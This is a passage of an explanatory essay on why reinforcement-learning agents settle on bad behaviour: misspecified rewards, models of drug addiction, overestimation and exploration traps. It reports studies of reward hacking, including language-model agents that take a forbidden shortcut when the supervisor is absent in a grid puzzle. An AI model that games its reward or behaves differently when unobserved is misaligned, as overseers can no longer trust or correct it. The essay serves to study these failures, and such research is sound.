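If designers reward a useful step towards the goal, exploiting that reward can become the optimal policy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses rewards in which a state's own reward is confused with its value, meaning the reward it leads to later.

Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state that gives a reward of 0, and at each step it has only a small chance ε of leaving for an intermediate state. The intermediate state gives a reward of −1, and the agent can stay there or move on to the goal. The goal gives a large reward M and returns the agent to the common state.

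With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average, and the agent's average reward is 99/102 ≈ 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer mistakenly gives the intermediate state a reward of 5 because it leads to the goal. Staying there forever then yields 5 per step, while completing the cycle yields only 105/102 ≈ 1.03. The optimal policy is to stay, although this yields −1 per step under the true reward, the worst possible average.

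Any reward above 0.99 for the intermediate state has the same effect. If the given reward is a weighted average of the true reward and the value function, a weight of just over 2 per cent on value is enough to cause it. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed weight on value, however small, the worst policy becomes optimal when M is large enough and ε small enough.

People can introduce this error when they train a reward function through their choices. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables and eat them only to stay healthy. Common methods of learning rewards assume that people compare only the rewards in the behaviour they are shown, and so infer that this person likes vegetables. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people also consider what will happen next, and compare single steps from the same starting point, then with enough data the learned reward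 equals the value function plus a constant.

They point to an agent that earlier researchers had trained with a learned reward on the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to use a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The learned reward was high when the agent climbed, which suggests the same error.

The general theorem applies only to the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems wherever the agent cannot often revisit the most rewarding states but can easily stay in a state that merely leads to them.

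Designers can reward progress safely by using a 1999 result from Ng and colleagues, which Osei describes. They give each state s a number φ(s) and add a bonus of gφ(s′) − φ(s) whenever the agent moves from s to s′. The agent gains the bonus on reaching a promising state and loses it on leaving, so the bonus does not change which policy is optimal. An agent that stayed on the top rung would collect no net bonus.

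### Changing the reward or the agent's access to it

This property makes such bonuses useless against an exploit that is already optimal. In the button problem with g = 0.9, let φ be 5 in state B and 0 in state A. The agent gets a bonus of 4.5 for starting work and loses 5 one step later. After discounting, that loss is 4.5, so it cancels the bonus. The agent may discover the reward for work sooner, but at R = 2 pressing the button is still optimal.

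To make work optimal, the designer has to raise R above 2.11 or cut the reward for pressing from 1 to 0.94. Similarly, in Becker and Murphy's theory, a higher price can change addicts' plans, but addicts learn nothing new from a warning.

If designers cannot correct the reward, they may be able to limit the agent's access to it. Africa and Ting did this by collecting the model's self-grades but basing the reward on an external score. They caution that a more capable model might still inflate its grades to influence decisions about its deployment. Skalse and colleagues recommend restricting the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and testing a trained policy before deploying it.

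Designers can also aim for a narrower guarantee than safety over all policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares only a reference policy and the policy that is optimal under the repaired reward. Under the paper's assumptions, if the optimal policy has a higher return than the reference policy under the repaired reward, it does at least as well as the reference policy under the true reward.

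Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that no repair can be complete. From five assumptions, including limited resources and an evaluation that covers only some aspects of quality, they prove that an optimised agent will put too little effort into the aspects left out. They call reward hacking "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". But their result concerns whatever the evaluation omits, so designers can still correct a particular exploit once they have found it. After designers raise R to 3, better learning or more exploration can help an agent with g = 0.9 that keeps pressing.

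## When learning overstates the value of the exploit

With g = 0.9 and R = 3, always pressing the button is a mistake, but even an experienced agent can make it. The agent may have finished the work hundreds of times and learned exactly how much reward it gives, yet still press because it overestimates the button's value. Redish's 2004 model of drug addiction shows how a very small fault in the prediction error can cause this overestimate.

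### A surge that learning cannot cancel

Dopamine neurons fire in a burst when an animal receives an unexpected reward. Once a cue reliably predicts the reward, the burst comes at the cue instead, and the reward produces none. A prediction error should behave this way, and many neuroscientists think dopamine carries one. But cocaine raises dopamine directly, and nicotine and heroin raise it indirectly, no matter how well the user expects the drug. Redish proposed that this increase acts as a prediction error that never goes away.

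Apart from a small difference in how Redish discounts the reward, the usual error, r + gV(s′) − V(s), becomes

error = max{ r + gV(s′) − V(s) + D, D }

Here D is the surge of dopamine from the drug. The error is the normal error plus D if the drug is better than expected, and just D otherwise. With a step size of α, every dose therefore raises the estimate by at least αD, and the estimate grows without limit.

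In Redish's simulations, the drug gave an ordinary reward of 1 and a D of only 0.025. The simulated agents chose between the drug and another reward, whose size Redish varied. They picked the drug more often late than early, although a large enough alternative still attracted them. The ordinary reward accounts for early drug use, before the slow build-up from D produces the later compulsion.

### The floor under the error

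If D were added to the error with no floor, the error would be r + D + gV(s′) − V(s), the same as if the reward were r + D. The agent's estimates would settle at the correct values for that larger reward, and learning would stop.

With D = 0.5, such an agent would press the button forever at R = 3. Its behaviour and estimates would match those of an optimal agent whose button really yielded 1.5. Whether it was mistaken would depend on whether one counted the surge as part of the reward, and an economist could reasonably call it a rational addict.

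The floor rules this out, because no reward could make an ever-growing estimate correct. The floor also lets a much smaller surge change the agent's behaviour. At R = 3, work is worth 14.21 and a press is worth 13.79. Without the floor, D would have to exceed 0.42 to make the agent prefer pressing. With the floor, a D of 0.025 is enough. At a step size of 0.1, each press then adds 0.0025 to the estimate, so 169 presses reverse the ranking.

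| Presses so far | Estimate for pressing, D added without a floor | Estimate for pressing, with the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.79 | 13.79 |
| 100 | 13.81 | 14.04 |
| 169 | 13.81 | 14.21 |
| 1,000 | 13.81 | 16.29 |
| 10,000 | 13.81 | 38.79 |

An agent that correctly prefers work but chooses at random one time in ten will still press the button on about one choice in 20. After about 3,400 choices, it ranks the button above work. After 800 presses, its estimate of the button's value exceeds the true value of every state in the problem.

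The inflated estimate for pressing also raises the agent's estimate for work, because finishing the work returns the agent to state A, where it can press again. When the estimate for pressing reaches 20, the estimate for work moves towards 2.7 + 0.81 × 20 = 18.9, though work is worth only 14.21. The agent now overrates both options, but it overrates the button more.

Redish writes that the drug equation reduces to the normal one when D is zero. Taken literally, the equation would still discard every negative error, and that alone can distort learning when rewards vary. Suppose the button gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability. An agent that only presses has an expected return of 10, but its estimate climbs towards 20, the value of a button that always gives 2, because rewards of 2 raise the estimate and rewards of 0 never lower it.

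Something similar may happen in gambling, where there is no drug. *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) describes an earlier model in which wins raise the value of a situation, while losses lead gamblers to conclude that they were in a different situation.

The fault can occur even when values stay finite. Redish thought it highly unlikely that values in a real brain grow forever, and tried a version in which each dose makes dopamine 1 per cent less effective. This keeps all values finite, and the simulations gave similar results. In the button problem, D could then add at most 0.25 in total, which is less than the gap of 0.42. The ranking would still reverse, because the weaker dopamine also shrinks the reward that the agent learns to expect from work, while the floor stops the estimate for pressing from falling.

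### Price and blocking

Redish calls addiction "inherently irrational" because the addict ends up rejecting larger rewards for a smaller one. Redish used price sensitivity to distinguish this theory from Becker and Murphy's. In Redish's model, the drug's value keeps growing while its cost stays fixed, so users should become less sensitive to price the longer they take it. In one simulation, raising the cost reduced choices of the drug about half as steeply as choices of a natural reward, with slopes of −0.8 and −1.5. Redish expected a rational addict to be about as sensitive to the price of drugs as to the price of other rewards. Becker and Murphy predict greater sensitivity in the long run, so the two theories differ even more than Redish's comparison suggests. Yet in the 2021 chapter, Redish describes growing insensitivity to price as something the two models share, which fits Becker and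 Murphy's account of long-run demand less well than the earlier contrast does.

Another prediction concerns blocking, an effect the psychologist Leon Kamin described in 1969. An experimenter first teaches an animal that a tone predicts food, then presents the tone and a light together before the food. The animal learns little about the light because the tone already predicts the food, leaving no prediction error to drive learning. If a drug always produces a positive error, an animal given the drug instead of food should also learn about the light, so blocking should not occur.

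### What happened in rats

Panlilio and colleagues tested this prediction with cocaine in 2007, and their rats did show blocking. This is evidence against the simple model, which Redish built on assumptions about cocaine.

Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, suggested that cocaine was the wrong drug for the test. Cocaine slows the removal of dopamine but inhibits the firing of dopamine neurons, whereas nicotine increases the short bursts that seem to signal the prediction error. So they repeated the test with 134 rats, giving some food and others nicotine through a catheter.

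In ten daily sessions, the rats saw or heard a first cue. Half of the groups received it together with the reward, and the others received the two separately. In four more sessions, all the rats received a second cue together with the reward. Jaffe and colleagues then gave the rats two levers, one of which switched on only the second cue, and measured the share of presses on that lever. A share of 0.5 means no preference.

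| Reward | First cue had not predicted the reward | First cue had predicted the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Nicotine | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The rats given food showed blocking, and those given nicotine did not. But the rats given nicotine had not clearly learned about the second cue in either condition, so there was little learning to block. The difference between food and nicotine was also not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

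Jaffe and colleagues put more weight on the seven rats that had responded most to the first nicotine cue. These rats had a share of 0.74 for the second cue, which suggests that they did learn about it. But their share for the first cue was 0.91, and seven animals are too few to rule out blocking as the cause of the drop. Redish describes the result as "exactly as predicted", which is stronger than the data allow.

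In a further experiment, Marks and colleagues (2010) trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. In Redish's model, every dose adds value, so the remaining lever should have become more attractive. The results did not fit this prediction, and Redish accepts that they count against the model.

Other findings support parts of the model. In rats that had learned to associate a cue with cocaine, dopamine surged at both the cue and the drug, as the model implies. Later work found the two surges in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation. A study featured by NIDA (2019), the American institute for research on drug abuse, is more directly relevant to the model's floor. Dopamine neurons normally fire less when an expected reward does not arrive, but this drop was absent in rats that had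 given themselves cocaine. The rats may therefore have lacked the negative error that would correct an inflated estimate. The same neurons also responded weakly and at imprecise times to unexpected rewards, which the floor does not explain.

Redish answers the failed predictions by arguing that most animals that take drugs are not addicted. Most rats stop when getting the drug becomes too demanding, and only a small proportion, similar to the proportion of human users who become addicted, will do or endure almost anything to get it. The model may describe that minority. This is plausible, but researchers would have to identify the minority before the test, or they could explain away any failed prediction by saying that the rats were not addicts.

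### Revising the model

*A Neurocomputational Model for Cocaine Addiction* (Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues, 2009) raised three objections to the simple model. The model lets values grow without limit, cocaine does show blocking, and the model predicts no change in decisions about ordinary rewards, although people addicted to cocaine respond less to money and other rewards.

The model keeps the surge, D, but measures every reward against a baseline. In a healthy animal, the baseline is the average reward per step. Each dose of cocaine pushes it slightly higher, and ordinary rewards let it drift back. The smallest possible error is D minus the baseline, so once the baseline exceeds D, the error can be zero or negative. Learning can then stop, which allows blocking. In simulation, the value of the drug rose at first and declined after long use.

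A raised baseline also makes an agent impatient, because the baseline is subtracted for each step of waiting. Past drug use can therefore distort a choice between two ordinary rewards. Suppose the button gives an ordinary reward, and R is 3. A round of work takes two steps, so an agent that works earns an average of 1.5 per step. It values a round of work at 3 minus twice the baseline, and a press at 1 minus the baseline, so it prefers to press once the baseline exceeds 2. This happens if past drug use has raised the baseline more than 0.5 above the average reward. Pressing lowers the average reward to 1, so the baseline must then be raised by more than 1 for the agent to keep pressing.

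Redish, Jensen and Johnson (2008) made a larger revision in *A unified framework for addiction*, treating the surge as one of many ways decisions can fail. A person might overvalue a drug because of excess dopamine, form habits too quickly, hold false beliefs about what smoking will do for them, or care little about the future. Effective treatment would then depend on which of these faults a person has.

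Rats' responses to cocaine and saccharin, a sweetener, support the idea of several decision systems. When each reward requires more lever presses than the one before, rats will press more times for cocaine than for saccharin. When the same rats can choose between the two, they reliably choose saccharin. A single inflated value for cocaine cannot explain both results. Redish suggests that habit controls the repeated pressing, deliberation controls the choice, and the two systems value cocaine differently.

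### Wanting without a false estimate

Redish compares an agent's value estimates to "wanting" a reward, as distinct from "liking" it. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson measured liking in rats by their facial expressions. Changing the rats' dopamine affected how hard they sought a reward but not their expressions, whereas changing their opioid signals did affect their expressions. An addict in Redish's model can therefore want a drug more and more without enjoying it more.

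In *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), Zhang, Berridge and colleagues argue that an animal's wanting can also differ from the value it has learned. In their model, the animal's bodily state scales a cue's learned value up or down when the animal meets the cue, so hunger, thirst or a drug can change wanting immediately. A rat that has learned to associate a cue with an unpleasantly salty taste may find the cue attractive the first time it is short of salt, before it has tasted salt in that condition and had a chance to learn a new value.

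If such a state multiplied the agent's estimate for the button by 1.031 when it chose, the agent would press at R = 3 even though every value it had learned was correct. Zhang and colleagues propose that repeated drug use can make the brain's dopamine systems permanently more excitable, so that cues trigger intense wanting in people who know that the drug is not worth it. This resembles Bernheim and Rangel's cue-triggered mistakes. This kind of distortion produces the same behaviour as an inflated learned estimate, but better learning would not correct it.

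### Overestimation in artificial agents

Artificial agents can overrate an action without anything like a drug. Q-learning updates an action's estimated value using the highest estimate among the actions available in the next state. If these estimates contain random errors, the highest one is likely to belong to an action whose error is positive, so on average it is too high.

Suppose state A has ten identical buttons instead of one. The estimates for work and for each button have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.3, about 2 per cent of their true values. The highest of the ten button estimates will be too high by 0.46 on average, which is more than the true advantage of work. An agent with one button would press it on about 16 per cent of its choices. With ten, it would press one slightly more than half the time, although the extra buttons are worth no more than the first.

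The agent then learns from the inflated estimate. Pressing returns the agent to the same choice after one step, so its estimated value rises by 0.9 of the excess, while work takes two steps and its estimated value rises by 0.81 of the excess. The bias therefore favours the quicker option even when all actions are equally noisy.

In a table with a separate entry for each action, enough experience removes these errors, provided the conditions for convergence hold. A neural network shares its parameters between many states, so correcting one estimate can disturb others, and errors may persist or grow. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2016) compared the estimates of networks that played Atari video games with the returns the trained agents actually obtained, and found that the estimates were often much too high. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor,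 the agents' scores fell as the estimates rose sharply during training.

### Correcting the learner

A designer who saw an agent pressing at R = 3 might think the reward was too small and raise R to 4. With Redish's surge and floor, the reversal would still happen, but after 358 presses instead of 169. Redish similarly predicts that giving drug users vouchers for abstaining will work best early in the move from casual use to addiction.

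Removing the surge while leaving the floor at zero would not help an agent that already overrates the button, because its estimate could never come down. The agent would recover if the normal error were restored. After 1,000 presses, its estimate for pressing is 16.29. If its estimate for work is still correct at 14.21, about 40 more presses with the normal error bring the estimate for pressing below that, and the agent goes back to work. People are harder to repair, and Redish notes that a simple decay in value is a poor model of what happens when a reward stops, because animals often resume the old behaviour later.

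In 2010, van Hasselt proposed a remedy for the bias in Q-learning. The agent keeps two sets of estimates, and uses one to pick the best action in the next state and the other to value it. If the errors in the two sets are independent, an action whose estimate is too high by chance in one set is no more likely to have a high estimate by chance in the other. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver adapted this method to their networks and tested it on 49 Atari games, with scores scaled so that random play earned 0 and a human tester earned 100. The median score rose from about 93 to 115, with the games and rewards unchanged.

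## When the agent never learns that something better exists

Double Q-learning corrects the estimates for actions an agent takes, but it can't help with an action the agent never tries. Suppose that in the button problem with R = 3 and g = 0.9, every estimate starts at 0 and the agent always picks the action with the highest estimate, breaking ties at random. If it presses first, it receives 1, its estimate for pressing rises above 0, and it never tries working. The estimate for pressing then climbs to 10.

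That figure is correct for an agent that will press forever, and it is lower than the 13.79 a press would be worth if the agent went on to work. The error is in the agent's estimate for work, which stays at 0 even though one round of work followed by pressing would be worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 10 = 10.8. Unlike Redish's addict, who overrates the drug, this agent underrates the alternative and never collects the evidence that would correct its estimate.

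An agent that works first may still end up pressing. The reward arrives one step late, so the first round of work raises only the estimate for state B. When the agent returns to state A, it faces another tie. Only agents that choose work twice in a row avoid pressing, so three in four end up doing it.

### How much exploration is enough

If the agent has settled on pressing and its step size is 0.1, it needs 41 rounds of work before its estimate for work passes 10. If it chooses at random one time in ten, and half of those random choices are work, 41 rounds will take about 820 choices.

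Designers often reduce the exploration rate during training so that the agent makes fewer random mistakes once it has learned. The agent can then get stuck with a behavior and never learn that a better one exists.

| Share of choices made at random | Choices before work looks better |
|---|---|
| None | Never |
| 10 per cent | About 820 |
| 1 per cent | About 8,200 |
| 10 per cent, shrinking by 1 per cent of itself with each choice | Almost certainly never |
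| 1/t at choice number t | About 10³⁵ |

In the fourth row, the expected number of rounds the agent spends working is only five, however long it runs. In the last row, the agent never stops exploring, so it satisfies that condition of the convergence theorem for Q-learning, but no real agent will run long enough to benefit.

Jueng's agents had the same problem: they headed for a pit worth 5 when the goal was worth more. But such a trap is only one possible explanation when an agent misses a better option. Metoyer tested this explanation for one behaviour in the key-and-door puzzle and rejected it.

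### Irreversible trials and local optima

More exploration is the wrong remedy if a single trial can do permanent damage. Suppose the first press jams the door to B. An agent that never presses has a return of 14.21, while one that presses once can then do no better than 10. If the agent makes one choice in ten at random, it has a 99.4 per cent chance of pressing at least once in 100 choices. Once the door has jammed, pressing is the best policy left, so an observer who works out the best policy only after that will find no mistake.

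An agent can also get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change to its policy lowers its return although a large change would raise it. The original button problem has no such local optimum at R = 3, because each increase in the share of work raises the return. But if the agent must also choose in B whether to finish the work or walk away with nothing, going to B more often raises its return only when it finishes more than 70 per cent of the time. If it finishes half the time, a training method that adjusts the policy in small steps will push it towards pressing the button.

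The agent still gains by finishing more often whenever it is in B, so the outcome depends on whether it learns to finish before it stops visiting B. If it stops visiting first, it will stay with the button.

### When it is rational to stop testing

So far the agent has failed to account for the possibility that work might be worth more than its estimate. An agent that weighs this possibility correctly can also end up pressing forever.

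Suppose the agent knows what the button pays but not whether finished work pays anything. It assigns a probability of one half to work being good. If work is good, each finished round pays 6 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 3. If work is bad, it never pays. At g = 0.9, one round is worth trying as long as the probability that work is good exceeds 43 per cent, so the agent tries once. If it receives nothing, it lowers the probability to one third, which is below the threshold, and returns to the button permanently. When work is in fact good, half of all such agents give up after this one round.

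Patience reduces the risk but does not remove it. At g = 0.99, the agent keeps trying until it has failed four times in a row, and one agent in 16 abandons good work. No policy would give either agent a higher expected return, given what it knew at the start.

Economists know this result from Rothschild's *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974). A two-armed bandit is a slot machine with two levers whose average payouts the player does not know. Rothschild treated a shop's possible prices as the levers. According to *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010), he showed that a seller who follows the optimal policy with a finite set of prices may never learn the true demand. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* (Loginova and Taylor, 2006) explains that testing a price means giving up the profit from the price that currently looks best.

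Even a seller who can choose any price, and so can experiment at little cost, may never find the best one. Harrison and colleagues give an example in which the probability that a customer buys at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p, and the seller doesn't know which. At a price of 1, both formulas give 0.5, so sales at that price can't show which is true. A seller who assigns a probability of two thirds to the second formula, and considers only the next sale, will judge 1 to be the best price and charge it forever. That seller will earn 6 or 8 per cent less, depending on which formula is true, than one who knew the formula.

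Harrison and colleagues' seller ignores the value of learning, but Loertscher and McLennan (2020), in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, prove that optimal learners who take it into account can also drift into such a trap if they discount the future heavily enough. As their beliefs approach the point where the best action reveals nothing, their actions become less informative and their beliefs move in smaller steps. If each observation multiplied the distance to that point by either 0.5 or 1.5, ten of each, in any order, would shrink it to about 6 per cent of its original size.

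A highly intelligent agent can also fail to learn that something better exists. AIXI, a mathematical model of a maximally intelligent agent, plans perfectly given its initial beliefs. *AIXIjs* mentions a proof that AIXI nevertheless explores too little to guarantee optimal behavior in the long run.

### Trying a drug without knowing the risk

In Becker and Murphy's model, people know from the start how a drug will affect them. *Rational Addiction with Learning and Regret* (Orphanides and Zervos, 1995) drops this assumption. In its model, the drug harms some people more than others, and each person correctly updates a belief about their own risk as they consume. Their choices are optimal and consistent over time, yet those who become addicted regret having started.

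Suppose trying a drug brings most people a lifetime benefit of 1, but brings a susceptible person a net loss of 5 because they become addicted before they learn they are susceptible. Someone who thinks they have a 10 per cent chance of being susceptible expects to gain (0.9 × 1) − (0.1 × 5) = 0.4, so they try it. If the 10 per cent estimate is accurate, one in ten such people will regret a choice that was right when they made it.

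Trying the drug is worthwhile at any perceived risk below one in six. A person whose true risk is 50 per cent but who puts it at 5 per cent will therefore also try it, reasoning correctly from a wrong starting belief. Orphanides and Zervos conclude that the people most likely to fall into a harmful addiction are those who are prone to it but believe "it could not happen to them".

Regret alone does not show that a person's preferences changed or that they lost control, which weakens one argument against rational addiction. However, the theory does not explain why people pay to restrict their own later choices, and it cannot easily explain why participants in Allcott and colleagues' smartphone experiment kept underestimating their use.

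Rothschild's seller ends up worse off by testing too little, and Orphanides and Zervos's addict by testing something that could not be undone. Both made the best choice available to them at the time, so their losses relative to the best possible outcome did not come from an error in reasoning.

### Melioration: comparing one choice at a time

The psychologist Richard Herrnstein and the economist Drazen Prelec proposed that people can become addicted through a less rational process, which they called melioration. In melioration, people choose whichever activity is more rewarding now, without considering how their choice changes the later rewards of both activities.

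Let x be the share of a person's last ten choices that went to a drug. Suppose that taking it now yields 6 − 4x and abstaining yields 5 − 4x. The drug always yields 1 more, so a person who meliorates, choosing whichever option yields more now, always takes it and ends up with 2 per choice, while someone who always abstained would get 5.

This person may have tried abstaining many times and may know exactly what payoff it gives. Occasional experiments won't help, because a regular user who abstains once gets 1 instead of 2. If they keep abstaining, the payoff rises by 0.4 each time, but their total does not catch up with that of continued use until the sixth choice. They are at a local optimum and need to abstain several times in a row to discover that sustained abstinence is better.

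A sufficiently impatient addict in Becker and Murphy's model might make the same choices as the addict in Herrnstein and Prelec's, but would have counted the later losses and accepted them. Herrnstein and Prelec's addict leaves those losses out of the decision.

### Language models in small grids

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) looked for exploration failures in language models. They made text versions of a set of small grid puzzles designed in 2017 for safety research. The model sees the grid as characters, reasons in writing and chooses a direction to move. The prompt does not explain the goal or the rewards.

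They trained four open models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The training method compares four attempts at the same puzzle and makes the model more likely to repeat the better ones. If none of the four finds a good solution, the method can only reinforce the least bad. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, a group of four contains a success about 0.4 per cent of the time.

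Çağatan and Zhao report that the models locked into nearby rewarding strategies before finding better ones, and attribute this to the models' initial ability to read the grid and head for the nearest reward. But the models' three failures have different causes.

| Puzzle | What the models learned | Was something better available under the trained reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | Take a forbidden shortcut that carries no penalty when the supervisor is away | No |
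| Boat Race | Step on and off one arrow tile instead of running laps | Barely |
| Island Navigation | Walk into the water, which ends the episode | Yes |

Metoyer points out that the exploit in Absent Supervisor also scores higher on the reward being optimised. A model that explored perfectly would still choose the exploit, so choosing it is optimal exploitation.

In Boat Race, the two largest trained models earned about 22 points of training reward by stepping back and forth. Çağatan and Zhao put the maximum at about 50, but a much larger model that wasn't trained on the puzzle earned only 24 by running nearly perfect laps. The laps were far better by the intended objective, on which that model scored 48 and the trained models about 0, but discovering them would have earned the trained models little extra reward.

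Island Navigation is a clear exploration trap. Reaching the goal earns about 45 points, and the reward used in training matches the intended objective, so drowning is not reward hacking. The smaller models mistook water for the goal. The agent loses 1 point per step, so an attempt that ended quickly in the water scored higher than one that wandered and found nothing. This failure is hard to attribute to a lack of competence. At 14 billion parameters, one training run learned to reach the goal, but the result was not stable across runs.

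Çağatan and Zhao then tried prompts that told the model to consider unexplored areas and to question the obvious move. These delayed the exploit in Absent Supervisor but did not prevent it. A longer record of the model's own moves did not prevent it either. Since the exploit was optimal there, these failures are weak evidence about whether the same remedies would help a model that is stuck on a worse strategy.

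Two other remedies failed in Island Navigation. The first gave credit to individual steps instead of whole attempts. The second was an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for varying its word choices. A small bonus changed nothing, and one ten times larger made the output incoherent.

Çağatan and Zhao suggest that varying single words is the wrong kind of exploration, because the model needs to stick with an alternative for many moves. If a better route takes five moves, and the model has a one in ten chance of making each, it will complete the route once in 100,000 attempts on average. This explanation is plausible, but they tested only two sizes of bonus, and their results do not rule out other ways of exploring.

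### Helping the agent find the alternative

Raising the reward for work doesn't help an agent that never works. Even at R = 300, the greedy agent from the start of this section would press forever once it began. A better approach is to start every estimate at 20, which is higher than anything in the problem is worth at R = 3. Both actions then turn out worse than estimated, so the agent keeps switching between them until it learns that work is better, without any random choices.

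Designers can also reward curiosity, but this can create a new exploit. In an experiment that Metoyer describes, Burda and colleagues rewarded an agent for encountering things it could not predict, then gave it an action that changed the channel on a "noisy TV" showing random pictures. The pictures never became predictable, so they kept producing surprise, much as the drug in Redish's model keeps producing a prediction error. The TV drastically slowed learning, although some agents still found the real reward.

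The agents in *AIXIjs* that sought out uncertain observations similarly got "hooked on noise" and stopped exploring. Another agent, which was rewarded according to how much its beliefs changed, explored normally because noise did not change them.

Another method, Thompson sampling, picks one hypothesis about the world at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts on it for a while. The agent therefore follows a sustained plan instead of just varying single moves. In the same software, Thompson sampling outperformed Q-learning with random exploration, but it started slowly and did not find the reward within the first 50 steps in any of 50 runs. For the pricing problem, Harrison and colleagues modified the short-sighted policy in two ways. Either change keeps the seller's expected loss, compared with someone who knows the demand, below a fixed limit, however many customers arrive.

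Demonstrations can replace exploration altogether. Q-learning can learn from actions that someone else chose, so replaying a recording of one round of work 41 times would get the agent that had settled on pressing to switch to working. Language models can also use a plain description of what to do. When Çağatan and Zhao told an untrained model to complete laps in Boat Race, its reward rose from −20 to 7, and its score on the intended objective rose from −9 to 22.

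Starting some episodes in B only reduces the number of rounds the agent needs from 41 to 25. The agent learns what B is worth, but it still has to choose work in A to learn that work leads to B. Varying the starting point is more useful when the agent is stuck at a local optimum. If the agent can leave B before finishing, starting there lets it practise finishing. Once it finishes more than 70 per cent of the time, small steps towards choosing work begin to increase its reward.

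When a trial is irreversible, the agent needs to know the consequences before it acts. Designers can let it make the mistake in a simulator that they can reset. A reliable test of susceptibility to addiction would serve the same purpose for people considering a drug. In Orphanides and Zervos's model, a warning could also change the decision of someone who underestimates the risk.

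## Two experiments on addicted learning agents

In 2018, Behzadan and colleagues added a drug to the video game Snake. In 2026, Metoyer gave agents a button that relieved artificial needs. In both experiments, agents earned less when the drug or button was available, although they could have ignored it and lost little. This suggests that the agents made some kind of mistake, but it doesn't show which kind.

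### A drug in the game of Snake

In Snake, the player steers a constantly moving snake around a grid. The snake grows by one cell each time it eats a seed, and the game ends when it runs into a wall or its own body. Behzadan and colleagues added a drug that can give a larger reward than a seed but also makes the snake grow faster, adding u cells instead of one. The reward is 20 for a seed, 20 × k for a drug and 0 for any other move.

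The researchers used an eight-by-eight grid that always held one seed and one drug, and a snake that started four cells long. The agents learned by tabular Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.9. For each of three settings, the researchers repeated the training 20 times, for up to 22,000 iterations, and ran 100 test games.

| Setting | Reward for a drug | Cells added by a drug | Reward per cell added |
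|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (k = 0, u = 0) | 0 | 0 | – |
| k = 1.5, u = 4 | 30 | 4 | 7.5 |
| k = 6, u = 8 | 120 | 8 | 15 |

A seed earns 20 points for each cell it adds, so a perfect player should take only seeds. Filling the 60 free cells with seeds earns 1,200 points. Taking as many of the stronger drugs as will fit, then filling the remaining cells with seeds, earns 920.

The baseline agents scored highest, followed by those with the stronger drug. Agents trained with either drug ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant.

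### Three possible diagnoses

The drug in Snake gives an ordinary reward. The agent can learn the correct value of eating it, as it can with a seed, so the drug itself does not distort learning. Behzadan and colleagues present their work as an extension of Redish's model, but in that model learning can never cancel the drug's effect on the prediction error.

*A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Prasad, 2026) makes the same substitution. It cites Redish as the basis for an agent that can visit a drug tile instead of walking to a goal, but each visit just gives a bonus reward. The agents almost entirely ignored small bonuses. Once the bonus was well above about 0.05, they spent between half and three quarters of their time on the tile and gave up the goal. Optimal exploitation would produce such a threshold, because repeated bonuses can add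 up to more than the single reward for reaching the goal. In Redish's model, even a very small surge would eventually make the agent prefer the drug, given enough doses.

Behzadan and colleagues also derived a condition under which an agent should become addicted. They compared the value of eating a drug with the value of eating a seed:

drug: 20k + gV(after drug)

seed: 20 + gV(after seed)

Their formal definition of addiction requires the drug to have the higher total. On an n-by-n grid with a snake of initial length L₀, they reasoned that no state can be worth more than filling the board with seeds, which pays 20(n² − L₀). The drug is therefore certain to have the higher total if

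(k − 1)/g > n² − L₀

They add that k must be less than u, so that drugs are a poorer use of space than seeds.

When the first condition holds, the drug's extra reward exceeds everything the agent could collect after eating a seed, so an agent that discounts the future at g is right to eat the drug even if doing so ends the game. The condition therefore describes optimal exploitation, although Behzadan and colleagues present it as a condition for addiction.

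None of their experiments meets this condition. They write that they chose k = 6 and u = 8 to satisfy both conditions, but at g = 0.9 the left side is 5/0.9, or about 5.6, and the right side is 64 − 4, or 60. k would have to be more than 55, and u must be larger than k, so a single drug would have to fill at least 56 of the 60 free cells.

The drug can be optimal even when the condition isn't met, because the condition uses an undiscounted value of 1,200 points for the board. Two random cells on the grid are about five moves apart on average. An agent that eats a seed now and another every five moves has a discounted return of about 49 points. The stronger drug gives 120 points immediately, so taking it is better than eating seeds at this rate, even if the snake crashes on the next move.

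Without discounting, the best choice depends on how well the agent plays, and these agents played badly. A training graph in Behzadan and colleagues' workshop paper shows average scores below 200 points, the reward for ten seeds. Eating the stronger drug twice earns 240 points. To reach the second dose, an agent has to steer a snake of 12 cells, a length that a baseline agent reaches after eight seeds. If the agents could do that, those with the stronger drug should have beaten the baseline. They scored lower than the baseline, so they must have eaten the drug fewer than two times per game on average.

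This looks more like poor play than compulsion. An agent that ate whatever was nearest would also consume similar numbers of drugs and seeds. A longer snake can be arranged on the board in far more ways, so if the table has a separate entry for each arrangement, an agent that takes drugs has more to learn in the same training time.

Behzadan and colleagues start from a model of distorted learning and derive a condition for optimal exploitation, but they suspect their results come from "confinement within local optima", which they say better exploration could resolve. They did not work out the best policy or try more exploration, so we cannot tell from their results which explanation is correct.

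### A button that relieves needs

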